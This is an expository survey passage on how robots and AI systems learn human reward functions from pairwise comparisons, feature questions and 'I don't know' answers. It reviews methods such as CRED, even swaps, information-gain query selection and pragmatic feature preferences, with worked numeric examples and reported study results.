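A car can't always pass half a metre closer to another car while everything else stays the same. It has to steer differently, which changes its position in the lane and perhaps its alignment with the road. Slowing down can change the gaps to the cars in front and behind.

If the learner shows the altered trajectory, the program can measure all its features and include every change in the inequality. The answer is still valid evidence, although it no longer isolates clearance. With a verbal question, the program can't measure what the passenger imagined. Someone who pictures the car drifting out of its lane may say "no longer H" because of the drifting, and the program would wrongly attribute the answer to clearance.

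Changing the surroundings sometimes solves the problem. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that the environment determines which trajectories are possible and what features they have. The same delivery route can cross grass in one map and concrete in another. In the driving example, a simulator could keep H's path the same and move the neighbouring car half a metre closer. This works only if the two clips can show different scenes, because moving the car in a shared scene would reduce G's clearance too.

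### Counterfactual reasoning without counterfactual questions

CRED (Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design) is a method for choosing which trajectories to show people. It asks them for ordinary comparisons, not answers to counterfactual questions. The program does the counterfactual reasoning itself, by calculating what the robot would do if a particular set of weights were the true one.

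The program samples possible sets of weights from its current belief about them and keeps a varied subset. It then computes the best trajectory for each set and selects the pair of trajectories whose comparison should provide the most information. An outer search repeats this in simulated environments with, for instance, different terrain or object positions, to find the environment that produces the most informative pair.

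In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) tested a first version of CRED with ten simulated users who had different true weights. The tasks were finding a route across a grid of different terrains and planning deliveries on street maps. CRED converged within 15 comparisons, while the next best method, which chose from randomly generated trajectories, needed about 25 when it converged at all. In new grid environments, routes planned with CRED's learned weights fell 0.7% short of the best possible reward, compared with 4.4% for the best competing method. On new street maps, the shortfalls were 0.01% and 0.33%. Only the grid difference was statistically significant.

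The grid results also suggest that each part of the method depends on the other. Without environment design, the shortfall was 4.5%, about the same as for random trajectories. Trajectories made for different weights can look alike if the terrain makes the same route best under each. A version that redesigned the environment but generated trajectories from the average belief did no better, at 4.8%.

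The 2026 version added two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and carrying coffee across a cluttered table. The correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for navigation. Tung and colleagues recruited 25 people, who answered six comparisons per task. For the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, compared with 0.75 for pre-generated trajectories in randomly varied environments and 0.51 for trajectories based on the average belief. For navigation, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. All of CRED's advantages in accuracy were statistically significant except the one over pre-generated trajectories in the table task.

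Pairs can be informative without being hard to judge. People gave CRED's pairs a median of 6 out of 7 for ease of comparison, against 4.5 for the pre-generated trajectories and 5 for those based on the average belief. They also reported a lower mental workload with CRED.

The researchers told these participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, rather than asking for their own tastes. This gave the researchers a true reward to compare with the learned one. The study shows that CRED can recover an assigned preference from a few answers. People whose preferences are vaguer might answer less consistently.

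CRED's pairs usually differ on several features at once, so they don't test one feature with the rest held fixed. They can still show how much of one feature a person would trade for another, because the program chooses pairs for which its candidate weights predict different choices. CRED is a serious alternative to the verbal counterfactual question because it looks for the same information and lets people judge behaviour they can see. It needs a lot of computation, since the program has to plan many trajectories in many environments before each question.

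### Even swaps

Decision researchers have long asked people to state exchange rates, usually to help them make their own decisions. Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa (1998), in *Even Swaps*, proposed a method for choosing among options that differ on several objectives. The person changes an option on one attribute and works out what change on another would exactly make up for it. The result is an imaginary option as good as the original but easier to compare with the rest.

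Hilton's (2022) course slides, *Making Decisions*, retell the article's example of a consultant choosing an office. One office, Baranov, has a 20-minute commute and 70% customer access, while the other two remaining offices have 25-minute commutes. The consultant decides that raising customer access to 78% would make up for five more minutes of commuting, so he replaces Baranov with an imaginary office that has a 25-minute commute and 78% access. All three offices now have the same commute, so he can ignore it. After similar swaps, including 250 square feet of space for $250 a month, one office is at least as good as the others on everything.

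Each swap is a flip point. In the first one, 8 percentage points of customer access are worth five minutes of commuting. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) describes the method as exploring the curve that joins equally preferred options. It also describes the method as intuitive, because each swap involves only two attributes and the person never has to think about utilities.

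The slides give two pieces of advice that also apply to counterfactual questions. The first is to focus on the size of a swap, not on how important the objective seems overall, for the same reason that a feature's contribution differs from its weight. The second is to remember that the value of a change depends on the starting point. A passenger might give up 25 km/h for an extra metre when the neighbouring car is very close, but nothing for an extra metre when it is 20 m away. A linear reward uses the same exchange rate in both situations, so a flip point measured in one may lead the program to infer the wrong trade-off in the other.

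*Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps* (Bhattacharjya and Kephart, 2014) turns the method into a procedure for learning a person's weights. The program proposes swaps and updates a probability distribution over the weights after each answer. It treats a stated value as a range because swap questions are hard to answer. In the car example, a stated flip point of 0.4 m might be treated as anywhere from 0.3 m to 0.5 m, which puts the exchange rate between 20 and 33.

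In simulations with eight options and five attributes, learning from the answers reduced the average number of steps from 14.4 to 11.5. The steps included questions to the user and simplifications the program could make by itself. With only two options, learning made little difference. The simulated users answered according to the additive model the program assumed, and the paper recommends testing with real people next.

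Bhattacharjya and Kephart also show that some swaps have no answer. If a car is doing 20 km/h and a passenger would give up 25 km/h for another metre of clearance, no reduction in speed can balance the extra metre. They prove that when each of two options is better on one of the two attributes, at least one of the two possible swaps, equalising the first attribute or equalising the second, must have an answer. The proof assumes consistent answers, but the paper cites behavioural research in which people's answers to a swap and its reverse did not agree.

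### Asking for the flip point directly

A learner could avoid several yes/no questions by asking, "How much extra clearance would make the two cars equally good?" *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) calls this an indifference adjustment. QUIVER, the program it describes, searches for a good design when testing designs takes a lot of resources and the user's priorities are unknown. At each step it tests another design, asks for a comparison or asks for an adjustment, depending on which should bring the greatest improvement for the resources used. It asks for an adjustment rather than a comparison when the adjustment is expected to give more information for the resources used.

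The best mixture depended on the problem. On an easy benchmark, 80% of the program's preference questions were comparisons. On a hard one, the share of adjustments rose to 35%, but most questions were still comparisons. On the hard problems, QUIVER's recommended designs had about 25% less regret than those of the competing methods. The users were again simulated, and their stated adjustments were correct apart from random errors.

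Burnat cites a study by Haidinger and colleagues in which 83 roofing professionals needed only about 15% more time and mental effort for an adjustment than for a comparison. An adjustment gives a number instead of a yes or no, so the extra effort seems well worth it, provided that the number agrees with what people choose.

### Matching and choosing

People's order of preference often differs depending on how they are asked. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, distinguish *choice*, in which a person selects an option, from *matching*, in which the person sets a value that makes two options equally attractive. A matching question might ask what chance of winning $750 is as attractive as a 1 in 10 chance of winning $2,500. Standard theory assumes *procedure invariance*, meaning that both methods should produce the same order of preference, just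 as a pan balance and a spring scale should agree on which of two objects is heavier.

People give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they match, a pattern called the *prominence effect*. Tversky and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning each task encourages. Matching requires a quantitative trade-off, while someone choosing can look for a simple argument, such as that one option is better on the most important attribute.

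The effect can be very large. *The Prominence Effect in Health-Care Priority Setting* (Persson et al., 2022) asked 1,348 people, including members of the Swedish public and international experts, to evaluate medical treatments as policymakers. Participants first indicated what would make a more effective treatment and a cheaper one equally good. When they later chose between options they had described as equal, the public picked the more effective one in 92% of choices and the experts in 84%. If they had been indifferent, they should not have favored one kind of treatment so consistently.

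A passenger might do the same with clearance and speed. Suppose the passenger says that 0.4 m of extra clearance would make cars G and H equally good, which implies an exchange rate of 25. If safety is the prominent attribute, the same passenger may still choose H when its advantage is only 0.3 m, which implies a rate above 33. A program that fits a single set of weights to both answers would produce compromise weights and treat the systematic disagreement as random error. Estimating a separate exchange rate from each kind of answer would at least expose the conflict.

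It isn't obvious whether people would treat a counterfactual question as a choice or as a matching task. "Would you still choose H?" is worded as a choice, but a series of such questions with smaller and smaller differences is a search for the point where the two options are equally attractive. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) proposes that people give the prominent attribute more weight when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. If so, a passenger who notices the search may start to answer as if matching. A designer who wants the weights people use when choosing could mix the altered pairs with unrelated comparisons, so that each one feels like a fresh choice.

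## Which pairs to ask about, and when to accept "I don't know"

How much an answer teaches the learner depends on the pair. For cars A and B, the learner gets nothing from a plain comparison but a lot from a feature question. For cars C and D, the comparison provides most of the information. A learner that shows pairs at random therefore wastes some of the person's effort. Many programs instead calculate which pair to show next, which researchers call *active selection*.

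Before each question, the program goes through a pool of possible pairs and does the following for each one:

1. It lists the possible answers. With a comparison and a feature question about seven features there are 14, such as "A, because of speed".
2. It predicts the probability of each answer by averaging over its current belief about the weights.
3. It calculates how much each answer would change that belief.
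4. It averages the changes, counting the more probable answers more heavily.

The program shows the pair with the highest average, updates its belief after the real answer, and starts again. Basu and colleagues' program chose from about 7,000 pairs, so it had to evaluate about 98,000 possible answers before each question.

### Volume removal

The third step needs a measure of change. Basu and colleagues used *volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues had used for plain comparisons. The program multiplies its belief by the probability of an answer. Until the program rescales the belief, its total is P(a), the answer's average probability under the current belief, instead of 1. The volume removed is 1 − P(a), so a surprising answer removes more than an expected one.

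With a feature question, each answer a is a choice and a named feature together. The program looks for the pair that maximises the expected volume removed:

expected volume removed = Σ P(a) × [1 − P(a)] = 1 − Σ P(a)²

The sum runs over all the joint answers, whose probabilities come from the choice and feature formulas together.

The expression on the right contains only the program's predictions, and it is largest when all the answers are equally probable. They can be equally probable because the person's weights are still uncertain, in which case the answer will be informative, or because the person will be guessing, in which case it is worthless. Volume removal gives both cases the same score.

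Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest score a comparison can reach, because each answer then has a probability of one half under every set of weights. They also describe a robot that is learning how fast to move and asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the possible speeds in half, but few people could see the difference.

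Volume removal has still worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search, which usually stops at another pair before finding the useless one. Basu and colleagues' program could show identical clips only if the pool contained them. The clips in each pair came from two different reward functions, but these sometimes lead to nearly the same path.

### Information gain

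The alternative is to choose the pair with the highest expected information, which is the same difference between two entropies that sets the one-bit limit on a comparison. This measure subtracts the noise in the person's answers, so guesses add nothing to the score. Basu and colleagues mention it as an option but did not use it.

The table compares the two measures for the earlier candidates, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), with both rationality coefficients at 2.5 and only speed and clearance on the list.

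| Pair | Volume removed, comparison only | Information, comparison only | Volume removed, with feature question | Information, with feature question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (A better on both) | 0.14 | 0 bits | 0.57 | 0.31 bits |
| C and D (each better on one) | 0.50 | 0.31 bits | 0.71 | 0.51 bits |
| Two identical clips | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0.75 | 0 bits |

With comparisons alone, volume removal gives C and D the same score as two identical clips. Adding the feature question makes this worse by giving the identical clips the highest score of all, because a person who sees no difference between them is equally likely to name either feature.

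Information gain avoids that mistake, but it still depends on the model of the person. The figure of 0.51 bits for C and D holds only if the reason is independent of the choice. If the reason only repeats the choice, the pair gives 0.31 bits, about the same as A and B. A program that wrongly assumes independence would favour the pairs for which it counts evidence twice.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two measures on plain comparisons. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning in all four of their simulated tasks. They then asked 15 people about simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 people about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions selected by each measure, in random order, without knowing which measure had selected which question. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in every task. In the driving and tossing tasks, they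 also preferred the final behaviour learned from those questions.

Like volume removal, information gain optimizes only the next question. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, with a fixed pool of pairs, the program still gets at least 95% of the information that the best possible sequence would give if it asks three times as many questions as that sequence.

Information gain remains the standard way to choose pairs for small reward functions. Zhou and Biyik (2026) call it the state of the art there and extend it to neural networks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Their results also suggest limits to what selection can achieve. Across 12 simulated tasks, selected pairs led to significantly faster learning than random pairs for three of five ways of tracking a network's uncertainty, but not for the other two, which included their own method. That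 method learned at least as well as the others, so it had less to gain from selection.

Other researchers question whether information about the weights is the right goal. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that the most informative trajectories are often not very good ones. As the robot's estimate approaches the truth, the information measure favours trajectories that have little to do with what the person wants, so people judge unappealing behaviour just when the robot could show them something better. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) instead selects questions that help find a reward function that behaves like the true one, by a measure the designer chooses. For example, a passenger doesn't need to answer questions that only distinguish between sets of weights that lead to the same driving.

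### Why the feature question favours simpler pairs

Basu and colleagues noticed that their program picked different pairs when it could also ask which feature drove the choice. The two cars in these pairs differed on very few features, and the overall differences were small. The researchers explain that such pairs make the feature answer more useful.

If two cars differ on all seven features, several contributions may be of similar size, and the person has to notice and weigh all of them. If the cars differ only in speed and clearance, the answer shows which of those two contributed more. Reducing the difference to speed alone goes too far, because the person can hardly name anything else, so the answer reveals little about the weights.

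To make comparisons easier to interpret, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each pair's expected information. The penalty is smallest when the pair differs much more in one feature than in any other. Such a pair is easy to judge, but the answer to a feature question about it is usually obvious in advance, so the rule would favor such pairs too strongly for this purpose.

Simple pairs may also improve the comparison itself. Basu and colleagues suggest this as a reason the comparison coefficient in their pilot was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people give unreliable answers both when two options are nearly identical and when they are entirely dissimilar. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for the second problem because its predictions depend only on the difference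 in reward.

In the pilot, people in the feature condition were better at detecting a given difference in reward, but they may not have made fewer mistakes overall, because their pairs had smaller differences. The coefficient measures reliability per unit of reward. A coefficient of 1.6 gives 83% accuracy when one option has an advantage of 1, while a coefficient of 5.65 gives the same accuracy at an advantage of only 0.28.

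The small differences may also be a side effect of volume removal, which favors questions whose possible answers are about equally likely. As the differences between two cars shrink, the seven features become almost equally likely answers. The program may have picked some of these pairs because the answers were hard to predict rather than because they were useful.

### Skipping the feature question

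Basu and colleagues also tried letting people say "I don't know" instead of guessing when they couldn't tell which feature mattered. When someone gives that answer, the program ignores the feature question and updates its belief from the comparison alone.

To simulate this, they needed a rule for when a person skips. With n features, their simulated person skips when the probability of naming each feature is close to 1/n:

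skip if |P(person names feature k) − 1/n| ≤ ε for every feature k

They estimated ε at 0.066 in a pilot study. With seven features, 1/n is about 14%, so the simulated person skips only if every feature has a probability between about 8% and 21%.

The rule covers people who see no important difference, but not people who are torn between two features. Suppose a passenger gives speed and clearance equal weights of 0.5 and sees cars A and B, which tie on the other five features. At β_f = 2.5, speed and clearance each have a probability of 29%, and the other five have about 8% each. The passenger can't say whether speed or clearance mattered more, but under the rule they would answer anyway because 29% is above the limit.

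Basu and colleagues tested the option with one true reward function and averaged over 100 runs. They compared three versions after 40 pairs:

| Version | Probability of the true weights | Probability of all weights close to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The person must always name a feature | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| The person may skip, and pair selection ignores this | 0.016 | 0.8 or 0.9 (the paper gives both) |
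| The person may skip, and pair selection allows for it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Allowing skips helped, probably because it kept nearly random answers out of the belief. In the version in the last row, the program also predicted when the person would skip. For each set of weights, it scored a pair by the volume both answers would remove if the person would answer the feature question, and by the volume the comparison alone would remove if they would skip. This version did about as badly as one that never asked about features, which is surprising because a more accurate model of the person should have led to better pairs.

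Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal interacts badly with this model of skipping, and the formula gives that explanation some support. A comparison alone can remove at most 0.5 of the volume, while a question with 14 possible joint answers can remove up to 0.93. A pair therefore scores much higher if the person will name some feature, even if the answer is almost uninformative. The ideal pair by this measure falls just outside the skipping limit, where the person has to answer nearly at random.

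This probably isn't the full explanation, since volume removal should also have favoured evenly spread answers when the program ignored skips. Repeating the test with information gain would help, because that measure assigns almost no value to random answers. The test also needs more than one reward function, because a drop from 0.016 to 0.003 for a single one may not be typical. The simulations without skipping used 20.

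### "I don't know" as evidence

Basu and colleagues' program learns nothing from the skip itself. But a person who can't name a feature has revealed that no feature stood out. A program could treat the skip as another possible answer and raise the probability of weights that make the features' contributions similar.

Research on undecided comparisons suggests that using "I don't know" answers as evidence could be worthwhile. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" button to their comparisons. In three of four simulated tasks, the program learned faster when it used the "About Equal" answers than when it discarded them. In the fourth, there was little difference.

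A recent simulation found a much larger effect. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who may be undecided either because the options barely differ on any feature the person cares about or because important features strongly favor opposite options. They simulated people with 40 different sets of weights on five features and selected pairs by information gain. The table shows the error in the learned weights after 100 questions at a middling level of indecision, measured as the sum of the absolute differences from the true weights (at most 2).

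| How the learner treats indecision | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Uses "can't decide" as an answer | 0.014 |
| Makes the person choose | 0.16 |
| Drops the question if the person can't decide | 0.34 |

In Flanigan and Si's study, building indecision into pair selection helped a great deal, the opposite of what Basu and colleagues found. Flanigan and Si used information gain instead of volume removal, and their learner updated its belief after an undecided answer instead of ignoring it. Either difference could explain the contrasting results. The two studies also concern different questions, since someone may be sure which car they prefer without knowing why.

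Flanigan and Si simulated people who reported indecision accurately, apart from random errors, but they warn that real people may overuse "I don't know" to avoid the effort of deciding. The risk may be greater for a feature question, which people might also skip because they don't understand a feature or the real reason isn't listed. If the program treated every skip as evidence that the features contributed equally, it would learn something false from some of them. Ignoring skips loses some evidence but avoids this error.

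### Naming the feature before the choice

Merker and colleagues name the feature before the choice rather than after it, so their robot must work out in advance where its knowledge is weak.

It does this with a method from an earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). The method starts from demonstrations of a task. If a person always keeps a cup upright but moves it past a laptop at very different distances, they probably paid attention to the cup but not to the laptop. The robot measures how much each feature varies and compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or did not matter. High variation can also mean the person doesn't care about a feature, so a language model first filters out features irrelevant to the task.

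The robot uses the result in two ways. First, it corrects its starting belief by keeping what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, discarding what it learned about the neglected ones, and assuming that the weights of irrelevant features are near zero. Most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so choosing pairs by information gain automatically produces pairs that differ on them.

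Second, it tells the person what to focus on. The probability of a choice then depends on a separate rationality coefficient for each feature:

P(person chooses A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(β₁w₁d₁ + β₂w₂d₂ + … + βₙwₙdₙ))]

Without an instruction, all the coefficients are equal, and this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. When there is an instruction, only the features it names keep their coefficients, as if the person couldn't see the others.

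That is a strong assumption. Suppose a passenger has weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on clearance. The program shows cars C and D and asks the passenger to focus on clearance. The passenger forgets the instruction and picks C, which is faster but closer to other cars. The program attributes the choice entirely to clearance. If it initially considered clearance weights of 0.2 and −0.2 equally likely and used a coefficient of 2.5, it would now assign a 62% probability to the passenger disliking clearance.

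### What the simulations and the study found

Merker and colleagues simulated an arm carrying a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop, after demonstrations that had neglected one or two features. They compared the corrected belief with standard information-gain selection, which started from the uncorrected belief. The corrected belief led to a reward that was 13.0% higher after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten, averaged over all 20 combinations of neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the stove task.

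The corrected belief alone produced these gains, without any instruction to the person. When one feature had been neglected, the benefit of the instruction peaked early and then declined, partly because the program caps the length of the weight vector at 1. As the weight on the named feature grows, the other weights have to shrink. If a program starts with weights of 1 on speed and 0 on clearance, and focused answers raise clearance to 0.8, speed can be at most 0.6, even though nobody has answered a question about speed.

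The study with 12 people tested the corrected belief and the instruction separately and together. Each person went through all four combinations and made 80 comparisons, ten for each of two coffee-carrying tasks per combination. The researchers told everyone that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. In one task the robot had too little information about the laptop, and in the other it had too little about the person.

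Each change significantly improved the learned reward, by similar amounts, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. This makes sense because the corrected belief leads the robot to show pairs that differ on the neglected feature, and the instruction leads the person to look at that feature.

The instruction also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. Average workload was about 17 out of 100 with the instruction and 25 without. But people did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference for instructions. One participant found it easier to teach the robot when they "knew what it was unclear about". Another "liked balancing" the features without help, and a third did not know how much weight to give the named feature relative to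 the rest.

The last two comments point to the weakness that appeared in the simulations, where focused answers didn't show how to balance the features. The study had limited ability to show the consequences because it stopped at ten comparisons per task and assigned participants their goals. People with their own preferences might find it harder to set most of them aside.

### Before or after

When people are asked for their reason only after choosing, they weigh everything as they normally would. They can then name a feature that the program lacks, even if nothing had pointed to it. But the program has to rely on their explanation, which may only repeat the choice.

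If the program chooses which feature a person should focus on before they compare the pair, they don't have to explain their choice. This also handles disliked features better, because a nervous passenger who focuses on speed will pick the slower car. But the program has to pick the right feature, and it learns less about trade-offs.

The two orders therefore suit different stages of learning. If demonstrations show that a robot has neglected one feature, the robot could start with a few focused comparisons to find out whether the person wants more or less of that feature. Merker and colleagues suggest having the person attend to more features as the robot becomes more certain. Ordinary comparisons could then show how the person weighs the features against each other, and the robot could add a feature question when several features favour the same option.

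## Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant

When a passenger answers the feature question with "clearance", Basu and colleagues' formula treats this as evidence that speed contributed less than clearance, though it may still have contributed. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, go further by assuming that people who explain a choice are trying to teach the program and so will mention whatever was important. The program can then treat any feature a person leaves out as irrelevant to the choice.

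Peng and colleagues combine this inference with extra questions about each feature. Their main example is a person picking mushrooms, which differ in features such as colour, shape and weight. A chef may want a tasty mushroom and a collector may want an exotic one, so the program has to learn which features matter to each person.

### Comparing the options feature by feature

After asking which of two mushrooms a person prefers, the program asks whether they prefer the size of mushroom A or B, then the colour of A or B, and so on. Unlike asking which feature drove the choice, these questions show the direction of a person's preference. For example, a nervous passenger will prefer the slower car's speed.

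The program learns by adjusting its reward function to reduce a *loss*, a number that is high when the reward function gives the person's actual answers a low probability. For a comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's choice. The feature loss applies the same formula to one feature at a time and adds up the results. The joint loss combines the two:

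joint loss = (1 − λ) × comparison loss + λ × feature loss

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the comparison and the feature answers. Peng and colleagues tried a range of values and found that 0.5, which counts each feature answer as much as the comparison, consistently worked best.

For example, the nervous passenger prefers car E to car F, both overall and on each feature. E is slower by 1 and keeps 1 more clearance. The table shows the loss for two possible sets of weights.

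| Weights (speed, clearance) | Comparison loss | Feature loss | Joint loss at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0.8) | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| (0.2, 1.2) | 0.31 | 1.06 | 0.69 |

Both sets give E an advantage of 1, so the comparison can't distinguish between them. The feature answers favour the first set, which correctly represents the passenger as disliking speed.

Feature-by-feature comparisons reveal less about how much each feature counts than asking which feature drove the choice. A passenger who likes both speed and clearance will prefer car A to car B on both, whichever matters more to them. The weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) give those two answers the same combined probability, so a 50/50 belief between the weights stays the same, while asking which feature drove the choice would have changed it. Feature-by-feature comparisons are more useful when it is still unclear which values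 someone likes, for example whether they prefer green mushrooms to brown ones.

### Making new pairs from what people leave out

The program also asks the person to describe which features were important to the choice. It then creates new pairs by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and assumes the person's preference stays the same.

In the earlier robot arm example, every comparison showed a large red box and a small blue one, so the person's choices couldn't show whether size or colour mattered. If the person says "size", the program can swap the colours and add a pair in which a large blue box beats a small red one. A reward function based on redness gets this pair wrong. Adding the pair assumes, without asking, that the person would still choose the large box if the colours were reversed.

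One description can produce many new pairs, because the program can swap any combination of the unmentioned features. If the options differ on six features and the person names two, the program can swap or keep each of the other four, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the pair, 15 of them new. Naming one feature would give 31 new pairs, naming three would give 7, and naming all six would give none. Swapping a feature changes nothing if the options tie on it.

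These 15 pairs are worth much less than 15 new answers, since they all depend on the same description. They mainly push the weights of the unmentioned features towards zero. Across the 16 versions, each unmentioned feature favours the preferred option eight times and the other option eight times, so it doesn't help the reward function predict the labels.

### When the new labels are wrong

Suppose three features favour option A over option B, with contributions of 3, 2 and 2, and the person names only the first. The program swaps the other two and labels A as better every time.

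| Features swapped | True score difference (A minus B) | Is the label "A is better" correct? |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original pair) | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | Yes |
| Second | 3 − 2 + 2 = 3 | Yes |
| Third | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | Yes |
| Second and third | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | No |

One of the three new labels is wrong. Even with the two correct ones, the four pairs together still push the second and third weights towards zero, although those features contributed 4 points of A's 7-point advantage.

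If the program asked which feature was *most* responsible, "the first" is the right answer, and the person had no chance to mention the others. If it had asked for every important feature, they would probably have named all three, leaving no features to swap. Even if they had forgotten the third, the only new pair would have had a true difference of 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, so its label would have been correct.

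A label stays correct as long as the remaining features favour A by more than the swapped ones did. When people name only the top feature, it may have to outweigh all the others combined. When they name every important feature, only minor ones are left to swap, so the program is much less likely to be wrong. Swapping is therefore a poor match for the original feature question unless there are only two features, in which case the larger contribution always outweighs the smaller one.

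### Irrelevant to this pair or in general

A feature that didn't matter in one choice may matter in another. Peng and colleagues describe two ways to create new pairs. If the unmentioned features are irrelevant in general, the program can give them any possible values. If they are irrelevant only to this pair, it should use only the values the person saw. Peng and colleagues make the second assumption because it is more cautious.

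The general assumption would produce far more data. If four unmentioned features have three possible values each, there are 81 versions of each mushroom and 6,561 versions of the pair, compared with 16 from swapping. But many of the labels could be wrong. Suppose two cars keep 2 m and 2.1 m away from other traffic, and a passenger doesn't mention clearance because the difference is trivial. Swapping these values does little harm. Under the general assumption, the program could create a pair in which the preferred car passes within 10 cm of another vehicle and still label that car as better.

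Swapping only partly limits the inference to one pair, because a linear reward function uses the same weights everywhere. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot working near a stove. When the stove is off, its distance from the robot doesn't matter, so a person has no reason to mention it. The swapped pairs would then push the weight on distance towards zero, and the robot would use that same weight when the stove was hot.

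Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead learn how each feature's importance depends on the situation. They show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects one feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer that the two are equivalent, and so can directly indicate that distance from a cold stove makes no difference.

In simulations, after an initial 100 to 300 questions for every method, this method needed about a tenth as many comparisons as the competing methods to learn an equally accurate reward function. Twelve people then taught a robot their own preferences for two features, answering 100 questions about each. They rated the results significantly better than the unadjusted features, although the ratings levelled off after 50 questions. When asked how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, six participants had broadly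 the same preference, and the other six described five different variations. A rule learned from the features one person didn't mention may therefore be wrong for someone else.

### Results with mushrooms and flights

Peng and colleagues first tested their method on simulated people choosing mushrooms. Each mushroom had six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), and each feature had three possible values. The true reward functions were either *sparse*, depending on one or three features, or *dense*, depending on all six. The researchers compared plain comparisons, comparisons with feature-by-feature questions, comparisons with swapping, and the full method. They measured how much probability each learned reward function assigned to the truly best option.

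The full method needed the fewest examples to learn an accurate reward function, and plain comparisons did worst. Feature questions and swapping each helped on their own, especially with few examples. The full method's advantage was largest when the reward was sparse.

The number of swaps helps explain this. If the values are random, two mushrooms tie on about a third of their features, and each comparison yields an average of about 12 new pairs when one feature matters and about 4 when three matter. When all six matter and the person names them all, there should be nothing to swap, yet Peng and colleagues report that swapping also helped when all six mattered. They drew the weights from a range that included zero, so some of the dense reward functions may have had an irrelevant feature.

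The simulated people named exactly the features that mattered, so the program's assumption that the others were irrelevant was always correct. The experiment shows how useful this assumption is when it is correct, but not how often real people leave out a feature that matters.

The second experiment used descriptions that people had written about flights for an earlier study. The flights had eight features, including the price, the airline and the number of stops. The researchers used GPT-4 to convert each description into a list of relevant features, and simulated the choices. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than plain comparisons, despite the informal language. The program would have swapped any relevant feature that a description or GPT-4 missed, so if such mistakes occurred, the method could evidently tolerate some of them.

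Peng and colleagues then asked 36 people online to choose between mushrooms. Twelve answered only plain comparisons, twelve also compared each feature, and twelve also compared each feature and described which ones mattered. Each person answered 30 questions, five for each of the six reward functions from the simulation. The program learned each reward function from answers pooled within a group, at most 60 per function. The full method again gave the best results, especially for sparse rewards, and did not take participants significantly longer than plain comparisons.

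However, the researchers gave participants reward functions and taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. The people who wrote the flight descriptions were also given reward functions. Both experiments show that people can describe a rule well enough for a program to learn it. But someone choosing a mushroom for themselves has no list of weights to consult, and may not know which features influenced them.

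### When people say they ignored a feature

Economists have studied a similar inference in choice experiments, where people choose between products or policies that differ on several attributes. Some surveys then ask people which attributes they ignored. Ignoring an attribute is called *attribute non-attendance*, and the standard approach is to assume that an ignored attribute had no effect on that person's choices.

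In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked people why they had ignored attributes. They concluded that the standard approach of treating those attributes as irrelevant is inappropriate, because some people had not ignored them completely and others had ignored them as a kind of protest, which revealed nothing about their preferences. In *Joint Use of Attribute Importance Rankings and Non-attendance Data in Choice Experiments*, a study of Lebanese consumers' preferences for food-safety certification, Chalak, Abiad and Balcombe also found that attributes people said they had ignored could still affect how much they valued a product.

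These results are a serious problem for Peng and colleagues' inference. Saying that you ignored an attribute is stronger evidence that it was irrelevant than not mentioning it, but an attribute you say you ignored may still have mattered. Still, Chalak and colleagues' estimates improved when they used people's reports of ignored attributes, and improved further when they combined these with rankings of the attributes' importance. A reward learner could similarly ask for every important feature and then for the most important one.

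### Reducing a weight without removing it

A wrong inference does less damage if later evidence can easily correct it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) compares two ways of using language to handle irrelevant information. A robot arm learned from demonstrations of carrying a coffee mug, each paired with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marked which of 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant to the instruction. One version set the unmarked numbers to zero, and the other added a penalty to the loss if changing an unmarked number changed the reward.

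When the marks were correct, both versions did better than a program that simply received the instruction. When the language model supplied the marks, the version that deleted information did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while the version with the penalty remained reliable. If the language model wrongly leaves out the laptop's position, a program that deletes that position can never learn to avoid the laptop, but a program with the penalty still can, given enough demonstrations.

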